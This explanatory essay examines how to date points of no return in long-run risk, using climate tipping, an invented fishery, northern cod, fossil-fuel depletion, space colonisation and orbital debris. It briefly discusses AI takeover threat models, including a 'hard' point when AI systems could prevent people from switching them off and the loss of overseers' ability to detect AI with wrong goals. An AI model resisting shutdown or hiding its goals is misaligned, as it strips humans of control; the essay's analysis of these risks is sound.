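# Points of no return in long-run risk: how to tell when a window for coordination is closing

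## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent or repair a given loss. People who study long-run risk, meaning danger to the prospects of many generations and not only of those now alive, care about this moment because it can come well before the loss itself. Many of the dangers they study would require several governments, firms or communities to act together. Joint action takes time to arrange, and even a good agreement cannot prevent or repair the loss if it comes after the point of no return.

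The phrase comes from air navigation. Suppose an aircraft leaves an island with fuel for ten hours. It flies at 500 km/h through the air with a 100 km/h tailwind, so it covers 600 km of ground per hour on the way out but would cover only 400 on the way back. After four hours it is 2,400 km from home and has six hours of fuel left, exactly enough to return against the wind. Beyond that point the crew cannot get back. If fog has closed the destination for the day and there is nowhere else to land, the last chance to save the aircraft comes at the fourth hour, six hours before the engines stop, when the tanks are still more than half full and the instruments show nothing wrong.

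In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, applied the same reasoning to his own subject. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". The definition also works for any other danger that people are trying to reduce. Kokotajlo wrote the piece because people who were planning careers wanted to know how long they had. He thought the date of a visible takeover was the wrong one to plan around, since work that produces results after the point of no return comes too late. He sketched three scenarios in which that point arrives before any AI system holds political power.

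Kokotajlo allowed that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. In that case a single date is a simplification, unlike in the aircraft example, which is unusually clear-cut. If people could remove half of a risk this year, a third of it next year and a tenth of it in ten years, they would never lose their influence all at once. The date of their point of no return would depend on how much influence counts as enough to reduce the risk "significantly".

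In support, Kokotajlo quoted Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, from an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord was explaining his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its prospects intact. The estimate covers disasters that strike before 2100, as well as cases such as climate change whose worst effects arrive later but which becomes impossible to stop before then. He said that people should focus on the period in which they can still act, and not on the date of the disaster itself.

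Ord used an asteroid as his illustration. The critical time might be the last moment to launch a deflection mission, to start storing food and still have enough, or to start developing food substitutes. These dates differ. Deflection prevents the impact, while food only keeps people alive after it, so anyone who asks when it will be "too late" has to specify for what. The date also depends on what people can do. Ord was surprised to find that none of the deflection methods then under discussion would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction, because an asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across. Setting a last launch date for the larger asteroid therefore meant assuming a method that did not exist.

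### The pressure and the state

Pilots know roughly where their point of no return is. In most other systems, people watch a pressure (emissions, catches, military spending) and have to infer its effect on what they care about. *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2008) defines one threshold for the pressure and another for the state of the climate. The pressure is climate forcing, an imposed change in the planet's energy balance; doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about four watts per square metre. The *tipping level*, or tipping threshold, is the forcing that brings about a specific consequence if it is maintained for a long time. The *point of no return* is a state of the climate beyond which that consequence is inevitable even if the forcing falls.

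The world can pass a tipping level without passing the point of no return, because the tipping level has its effect only "if long maintained." Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. Hansen and colleagues estimated that, when greenhouse gases rise to a new level, about a third of the warming comes within a few years, half within about 25 years, and three quarters within 250. The forcing can therefore exceed the tipping level for a time, in what is called an *overshoot*, while the ice remains largely unchanged. If the forcing falls soon enough, the ice survives. They judged that the world was already in an overshoot, with carbon dioxide at 385 parts per million, and argued for a target of 350 at most.

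A system can be past the point of no return even when the pressure on it is below the tipping level. Once an ice sheet's breakup becomes self-sustaining, it will continue even if climate forcing falls back below that level. Someone who measured only the forcing at that point could wrongly conclude that the ice sheet was safe.

The tipping level is much easier to estimate than the point of no return. Hansen and colleagues could estimate it from the geological record, which shows how the planet settled under known levels of forcing. They called points of no return inherently difficult to define, because the dynamics are nonlinear and the models of the time responded more slowly than real ice. Even when the tipping level is known, it is unclear how far above it the world can safely stay, or for how long. They said only that an overshoot lasting centuries would drive heat so deep into the ocean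 that recovery without dramatic effects would be unlikely. Scientists can therefore estimate the tipping level with some confidence, but it does not give them a deadline.

### Why permanence matters more than size

Many points of no return do not determine humanity's future. The losses that matter most in the long run are what philosophers call existential catastrophes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The paper describes four classes of existential risk. The first is human extinction. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as nearly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is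 feasible. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, and in the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of the same name, he described this potential as the set of all futures that human choices could still bring about, which is worth as much as the best future realistically within reach. In the book itself, Ord (2020) wrote that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". Extinction leaves a single future with no human choices in it. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery leaves a few meagre futures. A dystopia that nobody can escape leaves people confined to a bad subset of the futures that were once possible.

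Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and perhaps a tenth of everyone alive, but Ord does not count it as an existential catastrophe because civilisation did not collapse. Bostrom makes the same point with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent the rest of human history. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of ordinary length.

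Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors or their descendants rebuild. If they never do, the war that spares one per cent is also an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom expects survivors to rebuild, and thinks that anyone who describes a permanent collapse must explain why recovery fails. How much such a war matters for the long run therefore depends on both the death toll and what the survivors have left to start from.

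Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the argument from the number of future lives follows from theories that measure an outcome by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Early extinction may not be an enormous loss under theories that count only effects on particular people, or that put preventing suffering far above creating happiness. But people who hold these theories are likely to count some other permanent losses. For them too, a worldwide tyranny that technology makes impossible to overthrow is different from one that falls after thirty years.

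On Ord's definition, the catastrophe happens when humanity's potential is lost, though the deaths may come later. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. A resistance forms and has good reason to hope, but the regime's AI technology has made its rule permanent, and only the inner core knows it. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe took place at the takeover, and that finding out about it later would be evidence of that catastrophe rather than a second one. She grants that one could reasonably resist this view. If she is right, a generation can live out its life after a point of no return while rationally believing that the point has not been passed.

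One of the definitions she considers also helps with Kokotajlo's worry about gradual loss. It uses objective chances, and says that an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of the future drops, from the earlier to the later, by a large fraction of what humanity's future was worth. She suggests 90 per cent as the threshold for "large", and says 50 would also be reasonable. The two times can be far apart, so a gradual loss over thirty years would count.

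### A shared fishery

In an invented example, several villages fish a bay that holds 10,000 tonnes of fish. Every year the boats take 1,000 tonnes more than the fish replace. The villages want the bay to keep feeding them, which requires a breeding stock. A stock or capacity on which recovery depends is called a *substrate*; in other cases it might be usable fuel, written records or political power. Below 2,000 tonnes, the fish are too scattered to breed successfully, and their numbers dwindle even if nobody fishes. So 2,000 tonnes is the *floor*, the smallest amount of substrate from which recovery is still possible.

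At the present rate, the stock will fall to the floor in eight years, and the nets will come up empty about two years later. The villages must act before the eighth year because they cannot stop fishing overnight. Their *action set* is everything we assume they can do, including how fast they can do it. Counting the fish takes a year, negotiating a closure takes two, and finding work for the crews and putting patrol boats on the water takes another. These four years are the *lead time*, during which the fleet removes a further 4,000 tonnes. The villages must therefore begin while the bay still holds at least 6,000 tonnes. That level, three times the floor, is the point of no return. The *window*, the time left in which starting can still succeed, is also four years.

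The calculation also assumes *perfect coordination*, meaning that every village carries out the best joint plan in the action set and no boat secretly goes out at night to profit from the others' restraint. This rules out cheating but leaves other constraints in place, such as the year it takes to count the fish. Villages that cheat or stall have less than four years, so this calculation gives the longest window they could have with that action set.

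The distinction that Hansen and colleagues drew between a tipping level and a point of no return also applies to the bay. The tipping level is the largest yearly catch that the fish can replace, and the fleet exceeds it from the start, four years before the point of no return. Even if every boat stayed in harbour from the ninth year on, reducing the catch to zero, the fish would still die out.

Small changes in the assumptions move the deadline a long way.

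| What changes | Floor (tonnes) | Lead time | Stock at the point of no return (tonnes) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 4 years | 6,000 | 4 years |
| The villages can close the bay within a year | 2,000 | 1 year | 3,000 | 7 years |
| A hatchery can add 1,000 tonnes of breeding fish at the closure | 1,000 | 4 years | 5,000 | 5 years |
| The fish need 4,000 tonnes to breed | 4,000 | 4 years | 8,000 | 2 years |

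In all four rows the bay holds the same amount of fish today and the boats catch the same amount each year. A different substrate would also change the deadline. If the villages could restock from a neighbouring bay but had nobody left who knew how to fish, an analyst would track the number of trained crews. Every estimate of a point of no return depends on the substrate, the floor and the action set, so a date has no definite meaning unless all three are stated. People disagree about whether any action set is objectively the right one, but an analyst can always say which one she used.

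*Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* (2020) finds the same dependence on what people can do, and how fast, in a climate model with random fluctuations. The runs cut emissions from their current rate to various fractions of it over a transition period. Cutting them to half failed to prevent tipping, however short the transition. To avoid tipping, emissions had to fall to a third or less, and quickly enough. Passing through the tipped state would still bring sea-level rise and droughts, even if carbon dioxide later fell as low as 150 parts per million. The boundary between tipping and not tipping was also less sharp than the floor in the invented bay. At one point on that boundary, where emissions fell to a quarter, random fluctuations could either tip a run or keep it from tipping, so even someone who knew the model's equations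 exactly could give only odds near the boundary.

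## Deciding what must survive, and how much of it

The invented bay example came with its substrate and floor already set. Anyone estimating a point of no return for a whole society has to choose both, and a careless choice can determine the answer before anyone measures anything.

One candidate for the substrate is humanity's long-term potential, which Ord wants to protect. Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, thinks nobody can use it that way. He argues in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that what counts as our potential depends on our values. Ord leaves those values to be settled in a "Long Reflection", a worldwide philosophical conversation that would start after humanity had reduced the worst risks. Kemp calls this a paradox, because people would have to protect something they could define only once it was safe.

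Ord could answer that people can keep their options open without knowing which is best, as a student saves money before choosing a career. But potential is harder to count than money. To say when it was lost, an analyst needs a measurable proxy for it that most good futures would require. This might be a number of people, a store of seed or fuel, or a capacity such as human control over AI systems or the ability to check that others are keeping an agreement.

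The philosopher William MacAskill defines the collapse of civilisation as a society's loss of the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technologies. Kemp objects that this has little to do with what most people mean by collapse, and that it assumes we know the full range of such technologies. The definition is still practical as a minimum standard for what must survive, because one can ask whether a given group of survivors could make steel, for example.

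### Three tests of permanence

A stock can fall very low and still recover. To tell a deep loss from a permanent one, it helps to ask whether the thing can regrow from what is left, whether something else can do its job, and whether people can make it again from what they know. When a library burns, the books do not regrow, but copies elsewhere can replace most of them and scholars may be able to reconstruct a few more. A language cannot be recovered in any of these ways if its last speaker has died and left no recording or text.

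Each question needs a time limit. A felled oak forest regrows in a century or two, which is too late for the shipbuilder, though it helps the shipbuilder's descendants. If every answer is "no" within the time people can wait, the loss is permanent for their purposes. The floor is the smallest amount of the substrate for which at least one answer is still "yes".

### Populations that shrink by themselves

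The simplest equation for a growing population has no floor above zero:

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the stock, K is the largest stock that the bay can feed, and r sets the pace of growth. Any remnant, however small, grows back. The fish in the invented bay did have a floor, and biologists call the effect *critical depensation*: a population below a certain size shrinks by itself. Besides failure to breed, the cause can be predators that take the same number from an ever smaller shoal. A common way to write it adds one bracket:

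dN/dt = r N (N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

A is the critical size. Between A and K both brackets are positive and the stock grows. Below A the first bracket turns negative, and the stock shrinks. (In milder depensation, growth per fish slows as the stock gets smaller but stays above zero, so recovery is slow but does come.)

In the invented bay, A is 2,000 tonnes, K is 12,000 and r is 0.1 a year. Without fishing, a stock of 2,500 tonnes gains about 49 tonnes in a year, and a stock of 1,500 loses about 33. Close to the floor the changes are tiny, with a stock of 2,100 tonnes gaining 9 tonnes a year and a stock of 1,900 losing 8. No fish survey could detect changes that small, so the stock could stay below the floor for years without the villages knowing.

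The equation also gives the time that the stock needs, once all fishing stops, to get back to 8,000 tonnes:

| Stock when fishing stops (tonnes) | Years to return to 8,000 tonnes |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 13 |
| 2,500 | 20 |
| 2,100 | 38 |
| 2,000 or less | never |

The biological floor is 2,000 tonnes, but if the villages can hold out for only twenty years, their working floor is 2,500. Accidental catches also raise the floor. Fifty tonnes a year caught in other people's nets would cancel all the growth of a 2,500-tonne stock, and any smaller stock would shrink.

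### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador show how hard it is to apply any of this to real fish. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock fell by more than 90 per cent in the early 1990s. Canada closed the commercial fishery on 2 July 1992 (Global Seafood Alliance, *Canada aims to rebuild a sustainable fishery*). Oceans North's *Northern cod decision repeats mistakes of the past* (2024) describes the closure as one of the biggest job losses in Canadian history.

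Overfishing was only one cause of the northern cod's collapse. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), the estimated rate at which adult cod died from causes other than fishing rose from below 0.4 a year to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Even without fishing, that rise would have cut the share of adults surviving a year from over two thirds to about one in twelve. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991, and many cod probably starved. Some of the deaths attributed to other causes may have been unreported catches.

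The stock was at its lowest in 1995. It then grew, fastest between 2010 and 2016, and has stalled since. Canadian scientists judge it against a *limit reference point*, the level below which they consider that serious harm is occurring. A stock below the limit is in the "Critical Zone". From 2010 the limit was the average total weight of spawning cod in the 1980s. In October 2023 a scientific review replaced it with 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) attributes the stock's improved status to the lower limit, not to more cod. Three assessments of the stock in 2021 show the effect. The last column is the weight divided by the ratio.

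| Assessment | Spawning cod in 2021 (tonnes) | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, old limit | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
| October 2023 review | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| March 2024 assessment | 423,000 | 1.53 | 276,000 |

(The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one. These figures make it at least two and a half times as high. Perhaps the sentence should have put the new limit at about 40 per cent of the old.)

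The reviewers had respectable reasons for changing the limit. They had extended the model from 1983 back to 1954, and could estimate for the first time how the number of young cod depends on the number of spawners. But the new limit also changes with conditions at sea. When more cod die young, the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch is smaller, so the limit drops and the same stock looks healthier, as the department itself warns. This makes the limit a poor guide to whether a stock can recover.

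The old label, "critical", suggested that the stock might have been lost, while the new one suggests that it left the danger zone in 2016. Neither limit marks the critical size A. When the reviewers fitted a curve that allowed for depensation, they found only limited evidence of it and no clear point below which breeding failed, unlike in a neighbouring cod stock. The stock's growth after 1995 is stronger evidence that it had not passed a point of no return in the strict sense. The revision withdrew a warning about serious harm but could not settle whether the loss was permanent, because the old limit had never measured that.

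The cod pass the regrowth test only if people can wait for generations, which is too long for anyone who lost a job in 1992. Replacement has not worked, at least by weight, because shellfish did not increase enough to make up for the lost cod and other bottom-dwelling fish. Young cod are back to about 80 per cent of their numbers before the collapse, but too few live long enough to rebuild the stock. Capelin remain at around a tenth of their old level. The 2024 assessment put the stock's chance of falling back into the Critical Zone by 2027 at 42 per cent with no fishing and 52 per cent with double the current catch. Anyone who named only cod as the substrate would have left out capelin, the food that the cod's recovery depends on.

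The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, after the stock's label changed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2024 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* (2024) set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, up from a maximum of 12,999 tonnes in the small inshore fishery that preceded it. Oceans North, a conservation group, said the decision risked undoing the progress so far. It also noted that capelin, at 9 per cent of their earlier numbers, had moved into the "cautious zone" after a change of model. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, put the new quota at about 6 per cent of the cod by weight, compared with more than half in some years before the collapse. The quota is modest, and most of the danger to the stock comes from elsewhere.

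### One chance at industry

Coal and oil take millions of years to form, so they fail the regrowth test on any human timescale. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that humanity has used up, or soon will have, the coal, oil and high-grade ores that any species needs to climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. He called this "a one-shot affair" because nobody on this planet could try again if we failed (reprinted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*).

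Hoyle was answering people who expected another species to take over from us. A new species might arrive millions of years later and find no readable books or unrusted steel. Human survivors a century after a collapse would be in a much better position, so his argument should be assessed separately for them.

The argument from resource depletion is weakest for metals. Mining moves iron and copper without destroying them, and much of what miners dug from the richest ores is now in bridges, rails and buildings, already smelted. Survivors could use this metal instead of ore, though they would need heat to rework it and would have to reach the steel before it rusted away.

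Fuel is a harder problem. Open-pit mines still work coal seams near the surface, but survivors would have to live close to them, and mining depletes them further every year. According to *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, the first commercial steam engine burned coal in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines so that miners could reach more coal. Easily reached coal thus helped miners get to the rest, and a society left with only hard-to-reach coal would have no such way to start. Kemp describes this failure in a speculative story about a future extinction, in which the remaining fuel is too expensive for survivors to use at scale. The story illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how likely it is.

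In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Lewis Dartnell, who has written a book on rebuilding the world from scratch, treats electricity as easier to restore without fossil fuels than high-temperature heat. In the extract in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), a society couples simple generators to windmills and waterwheels, moves on to turbines and dams, and runs electric trains and trams. Old solar panels would help for a while. They lose about 1 per cent of their output a year, a figure of Dartnell's that *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* repeats, so they would be down to half after about seventy years. Heat is harder because smelting metal, making glass and roasting the ingredients of concrete all need high temperatures, which today come mostly from fossil fuels, as Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*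 summarises. Wood grown for the purpose could supply some of that heat, slowly. The essay concludes, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?*, that a rebuild "might be possible after all. Then again, it might not."

Surviving knowledge makes recovery somewhat more likely. People who know that generators and germs exist can skip much of the search that took their ancestors centuries, even if they have to relearn the details. But they would still need a source of heat, and industry has arisen from scratch only once, which is too few times to estimate how readily it would happen again.

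Hoyle's claim that there is only one chance therefore looks too strong for human survivors, but the weaker claim that each tonne of easily mined coal burned makes a second chance worse holds up well. Survivors with large forests, fast rivers and good libraries would need less coal than survivors without them, so an analyst has to set a minimum for all these resources together rather than for coal alone.

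### Burning resources that nobody owns yet

Competition can also use up resources before anyone has had a chance to agree about them. The economist Robin Hanson worked through an extreme case, the settlement of space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who send out "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. The seeds that survive the trip grow into colonies and send out seeds in their turn. The number of seeds that one colony successfully delivers to the next stop is

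G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has built up before launching, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. Staying longer raises R but delays departure.

If colonies at the front of the expansion more than replace themselves, so that G is above 1, some of them could leave a little earlier with fewer seeds, still keep up their numbers, and pull ahead to become the new front. This process stops only when G has fallen to exactly 1. An oasis that produces a thousand seeds then loses 999 of them in flight, and the colonists have used everything they could grow quickly to gain speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns kindling to ash.

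A later agreement would not recover those resources, and it could hardly stop the front either, since its enforcers would have to catch ships already travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. If Hanson is right, the last good time to reach an agreement is before the leading colonists leave. That may be a long way off, because in the two cases he could solve, colonists shaped by this competition do not set out until growth at home has slowed.

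The result assumes that colonists' values differ or change enough for the fastest strategy to turn up somewhere, that colonies are free to follow it, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis. It also assumes that technology has stopped changing and that the expansion runs long enough, without meeting another one, for the fastest strategy to take over the front. Hanson names property rights and other coordination among colonies as a subject for later research, and *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". *Space races* questions the selection itself, because if ships can cross very long distances using limited resources, settlement takes few generations and competition has less time to shape behaviour.

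Even on Hanson's assumptions, the loss is partial. The first wave of colonists would leave starlight and much of the mass of stars mostly untouched if using them takes too long to pay off, and slower colonists might use them later. *Spreading happiness to stars seems* (2012) examines how much would go to waste in a contest between two neighbouring civilisations, one that fills its star systems with happy lives and one, the "Locusts", that cares only about expanding. The waste could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on how large a lead the Locusts gain by caring about nothing else.

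### Losing value by degrees

Such outcomes make it hard to set a single minimum standard. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule suits a world in which futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it. Bostrom had acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in value.

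The paper splits the gain from an action into two parts:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means doing nothing and 1 means acting. In the paper's example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would permanently lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. If K₀ is 100, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to expected value, and the worse future changes it by 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the government therefore lowers expected value by 4, but under Maxipok we should still form it because it raises P.

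Dichotomy might be defended in three ways. First, any civilisation above some moral threshold might drift towards the best future. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Second, value might have a ceiling, and a free and happy society of a hundred billion people might already be near it. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, so bad futures would still differ enormously from one another. Third, the best uses of resources might be so much better than ordinary ones that only a future devoted to them counts for much. The paper takes no position on this, but points out that different groups may divide up the resources anyway. If one group puts its share to the best use and the others waste theirs, the future could have any fraction of its possible value, depending on the size of that share. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, because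 it doesn't require a view about which values are correct.

Suppose rival groups are claiming the resources of space, and every ten years without an agreement, another tenth of the total permanently goes to groups that do nothing good with it. Greaves's threshold of a 90 per cent loss puts the deadline at year 90, and her alternative of 50 per cent puts it at year 50. Keeping nine tenths of the resources would require an agreement by year 10.

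Any one of these floors is misleading on its own. With the floor at half, an agreement in year 49 counts as a success just like one in year 1, although it saves 51 per cent rather than 99. An agreement in year 51 counts as a failure, and people who treat the deadline as final may give up while 49 per cent can still be saved. A population with critical depensation does have a real threshold, below which it declines to extinction. But where value is lost gradually, an analyst does better to publish how much can still be saved at each date, and to treat any single deadline as a choice about how much loss to accept.

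## Deciding what perfect coordination could do

An analyst who has settled on a floor must also decide what people could do to stay above it before she can date the point of no return. Readers raised this problem on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, in the review thread under Kokotajlo's post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. One of them complained that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world rather than a feature of somebody's plan.

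### A falling ball and a net

The critic's example was a ball with a mass of one kilogram, falling and gaining 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When does it become too late to stop it from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until we know what there is to catch it with. Suppose it is a net that tears if the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, exceeds X. The last moment then comes X/9.8 seconds after the drop. (The comment speaks of force, but its arithmetic only works for momentum.)

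If someone drops the ball from 100 metres, it lands after about 4.5 seconds. A net that holds up to 19.6 units of momentum has to catch it within two seconds, and a net twice as strong has four seconds. A net that holds 45 units can catch the ball at any point in its fall, so there is no point of no return before it lands. The critic concluded that it would be odd to treat the last moment for a catch as fixed and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

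The critic also doubted that people ever lose their influence over the future on a particular date. An AI takeover would be a physical event that a historian could date, but people would have lost influence through countless earlier events. The critic's half-serious examples were the founding of OpenAI, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's failure to drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection. It would be surprising, and would need explaining, if so many events came down to one identifiable moment.

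Kokotajlo agreed with much of this and thought his post had allowed for it. He had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now and could come to have much less. He measured the loss against their present influence, so even if they had far more five years ago, their point of no return still lies ahead, when they lose most of what little they have left. He offered to label the single date a toy model if he revised the post.

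The objection is right that the date depends on the net, but that makes the date relative rather than subjective. Once we know the net, whether it can still catch the ball is a physical fact, whatever anyone hopes. The shopper can solve her problem by working out the last moment for each net in the shop and comparing those times with the prices.

Kokotajlo measures the loss of a group's influence against what it has on the day it asks, so the answer depends on when it asks. Suppose the group's influence halves every year, and "mostly dries up" means falling to a tenth of the baseline, which takes 3.3 years. If the group asks in year 0, the answer is year 3.3, and if it asks in year 5, the answer is year 8.3. The date keeps moving later, even though less than a thousandth of the original influence remains after ten years. Present influence is the right baseline for deciding what to do next,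 since nobody can use influence that is already gone. To compare forecasts made in different years, an analyst needs a baseline with a fixed date.

In the invented bay, the breeding floor explains why the boundary is sharp, which is the kind of explanation the critic asked for. The case for a sharp boundary in people's influence over AI is much weaker, and a gradual loss seems the better starting assumption there.

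### Four meanings of "could"

Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that there is almost never a point of no return if we count everything people could physically do. Someone could always type in the code for a safe superintelligent AI, even though nobody knows what that code is.

The set of possible actions can be defined in four ways, each narrower than the last. The broadest set includes everything that physics allows. The second includes what people could do with existing technology if they could use it at once and in any amount. The third also accounts for speed, including how fast people can build equipment, train crews and negotiate. The narrowest includes only what the parties would be politically willing to authorise. Perfect coordination usually corresponds to the third set.

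Each rung removes some plans and adds none. Any rescue that is available on a lower rung is therefore also available on every rung above it, and the boundary can only stay where it is or come earlier as we go down. In the bay, which starts with 10,000 tonnes and loses 1,000 a year, it comes earlier every time:

| Rung | What the villages can do | Stock at the point of no return (tonnes) | Last year to start |
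|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Breed a new stock from any surviving fish | Just above 0 | 10 |
| Technology | Close the bay overnight | 2,000 | 8 |
| Speed | Close it after four years of counting, negotiating and preparing | 6,000 | 4 |
| Politics | Prepare for four years, then phase in the closure over four more | 8,000 | 2 |

On the politics rung, the villages refuse to stop fishing all at once. They agree only to reduce the yearly loss steadily from 1,000 tonnes to zero over four years, so they lose another 2,000 tonnes of fish in that time.

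In year 3, a politician who calls the bay lost and a biologist who says it can be saved could both be right. The gaps between the dates also show which work would give people more time to act. Persuading the villages to accept a sudden closure would add two years. Having the fish counts, the agreement and the patrol boats ready in advance would add up to four, and a method of breeding fish from a few survivors would add up to two more.

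The rungs can move over time. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post described two pictures of the future. In one, people can steer a little away from catastrophe today and less each year, until only a miracle would help. In the other, people are blind today but will know more and be able to do more tomorrow. Both can be true at once. If the villages learn to breed fish in year 9, they can save a bay that was past saving with the old technology. But a forecaster who counts on such an invention has to say when she expects it and how likely it is, or else she is using the physics rung without saying so.

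### When nobody wants to stop

The politics rung is the hardest to pin down, because people change their minds. Some writers on AI risk describe a *hard* point of no return, when AI systems are capable enough to prevent people from turning them off. They also describe a *soft* one, when people could still turn the systems off but no longer have the will, perhaps because economies, armies or personal relationships depend on them. They think the soft point will probably come first and be about as hard to reverse.

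One reader of this distinction thought the world had clearly passed the soft point already. Another pointed out that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers because people liked it. But this second reader thought the real point of no return comes when even the people in charge can no longer find out that an AI system has the wrong goals, or can no longer act on what they find. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that people were attached to the model, but OpenAI could still withdraw it again after restoring it.

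The obvious objection is that political will can return, so its absence is not a point of no return. The leader of a nuclear-armed state might decide that superintelligent AI has to be stopped, and force other states to negotiate. Voters who have lost their jobs might elect a party that promises to restrict AI, though elections may come too late. Defenders of the soft point answer that they have a worse situation in mind, in which AI companies and their allies have captured governments so thoroughly that nobody is left with an independent will to govern.

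The number of people who want to stop matters less than whether any institution could act if it wanted to. The will to act can recover from very little, as it does after disasters and elections. An independent regulator with its own experts, legal powers and access to the machines is much harder to rebuild once it has gone, especially if the people who would have to rebuild it profit from its absence. So anyone who claims that the world has passed a soft point of no return needs to show what would prevent the will from returning, which a poll finding little support for regulation doesn't do.

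A temporary loss of will can still close the window if it lasts too long. Suppose the hard point is six years away, a shutdown takes two years to carry out, and nobody wants one for the next five. The will returns in year 5, but the shutdown had to start by year 4 to finish in time. Checking only whether the will eventually returns would miss this.

### Debris in orbit

Researchers have calculated what happens in low Earth orbit, between 200 and 2,000 km up, under several different action sets. When two satellites collide there, the fragments can hit other satellites. Air drag slowly pulls everything down, but takes much longer at greater heights. In 1978 Donald Kessler of NASA described how collisions could begin to produce fragments faster than drag removes them, a chain reaction now called Kessler syndrome.

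A simple equation shows why the action set matters:

dN/dt = cN² − N/τ − R

N is the number of objects in a band of altitude, τ is the average number of years before drag brings one down, c measures how readily collisions create new objects, and R is the number that people remove each year. Collisions depend on N² because every object can hit every other, so doubling N quadruples the collisions. If nobody removes anything, N shrinks when it is below 1/(cτ) and grows by itself when it is above, so the orbit has a maximum safe level, whereas the bay had a minimum.

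In an invented band, τ is 100 years and the ceiling is 1,000 objects, but the band already holds 1,500. Each year drag takes out 15 of them and collisions add 22.5, so the number grows even if nobody launches anything. The point of no return depends on how many objects people are able to remove:

| Removals a year | Point of no return (objects) | When the band reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Already passed |
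| 8 | 1,525 | In about 3 years |
| 20 | 2,000 | In about 40 years |
| 60 | 3,000 | In about 70 years |

The equation treats all objects alike, and it overestimates long-run growth because a real orbit contains a limited mass that can break up. More detailed models show the same kind of instability.

*Earth Satellite Population Instability* (Liou and Johnson, 2006) used a NASA model to simulate what would happen if nobody launched anything after December 2004. At each step, the model estimates the chance that each intact object explodes and that each pair of objects collides, then draws random numbers to decide which events occur. Over fifty runs of 200 years each, the number of objects larger than 10 cm stayed roughly constant until 2055, as new fragments replaced the debris that drag removed, and then grew. The runs averaged 18.2 collisions, of which 10.8 were catastrophic, meaning they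 shattered the object that was hit.

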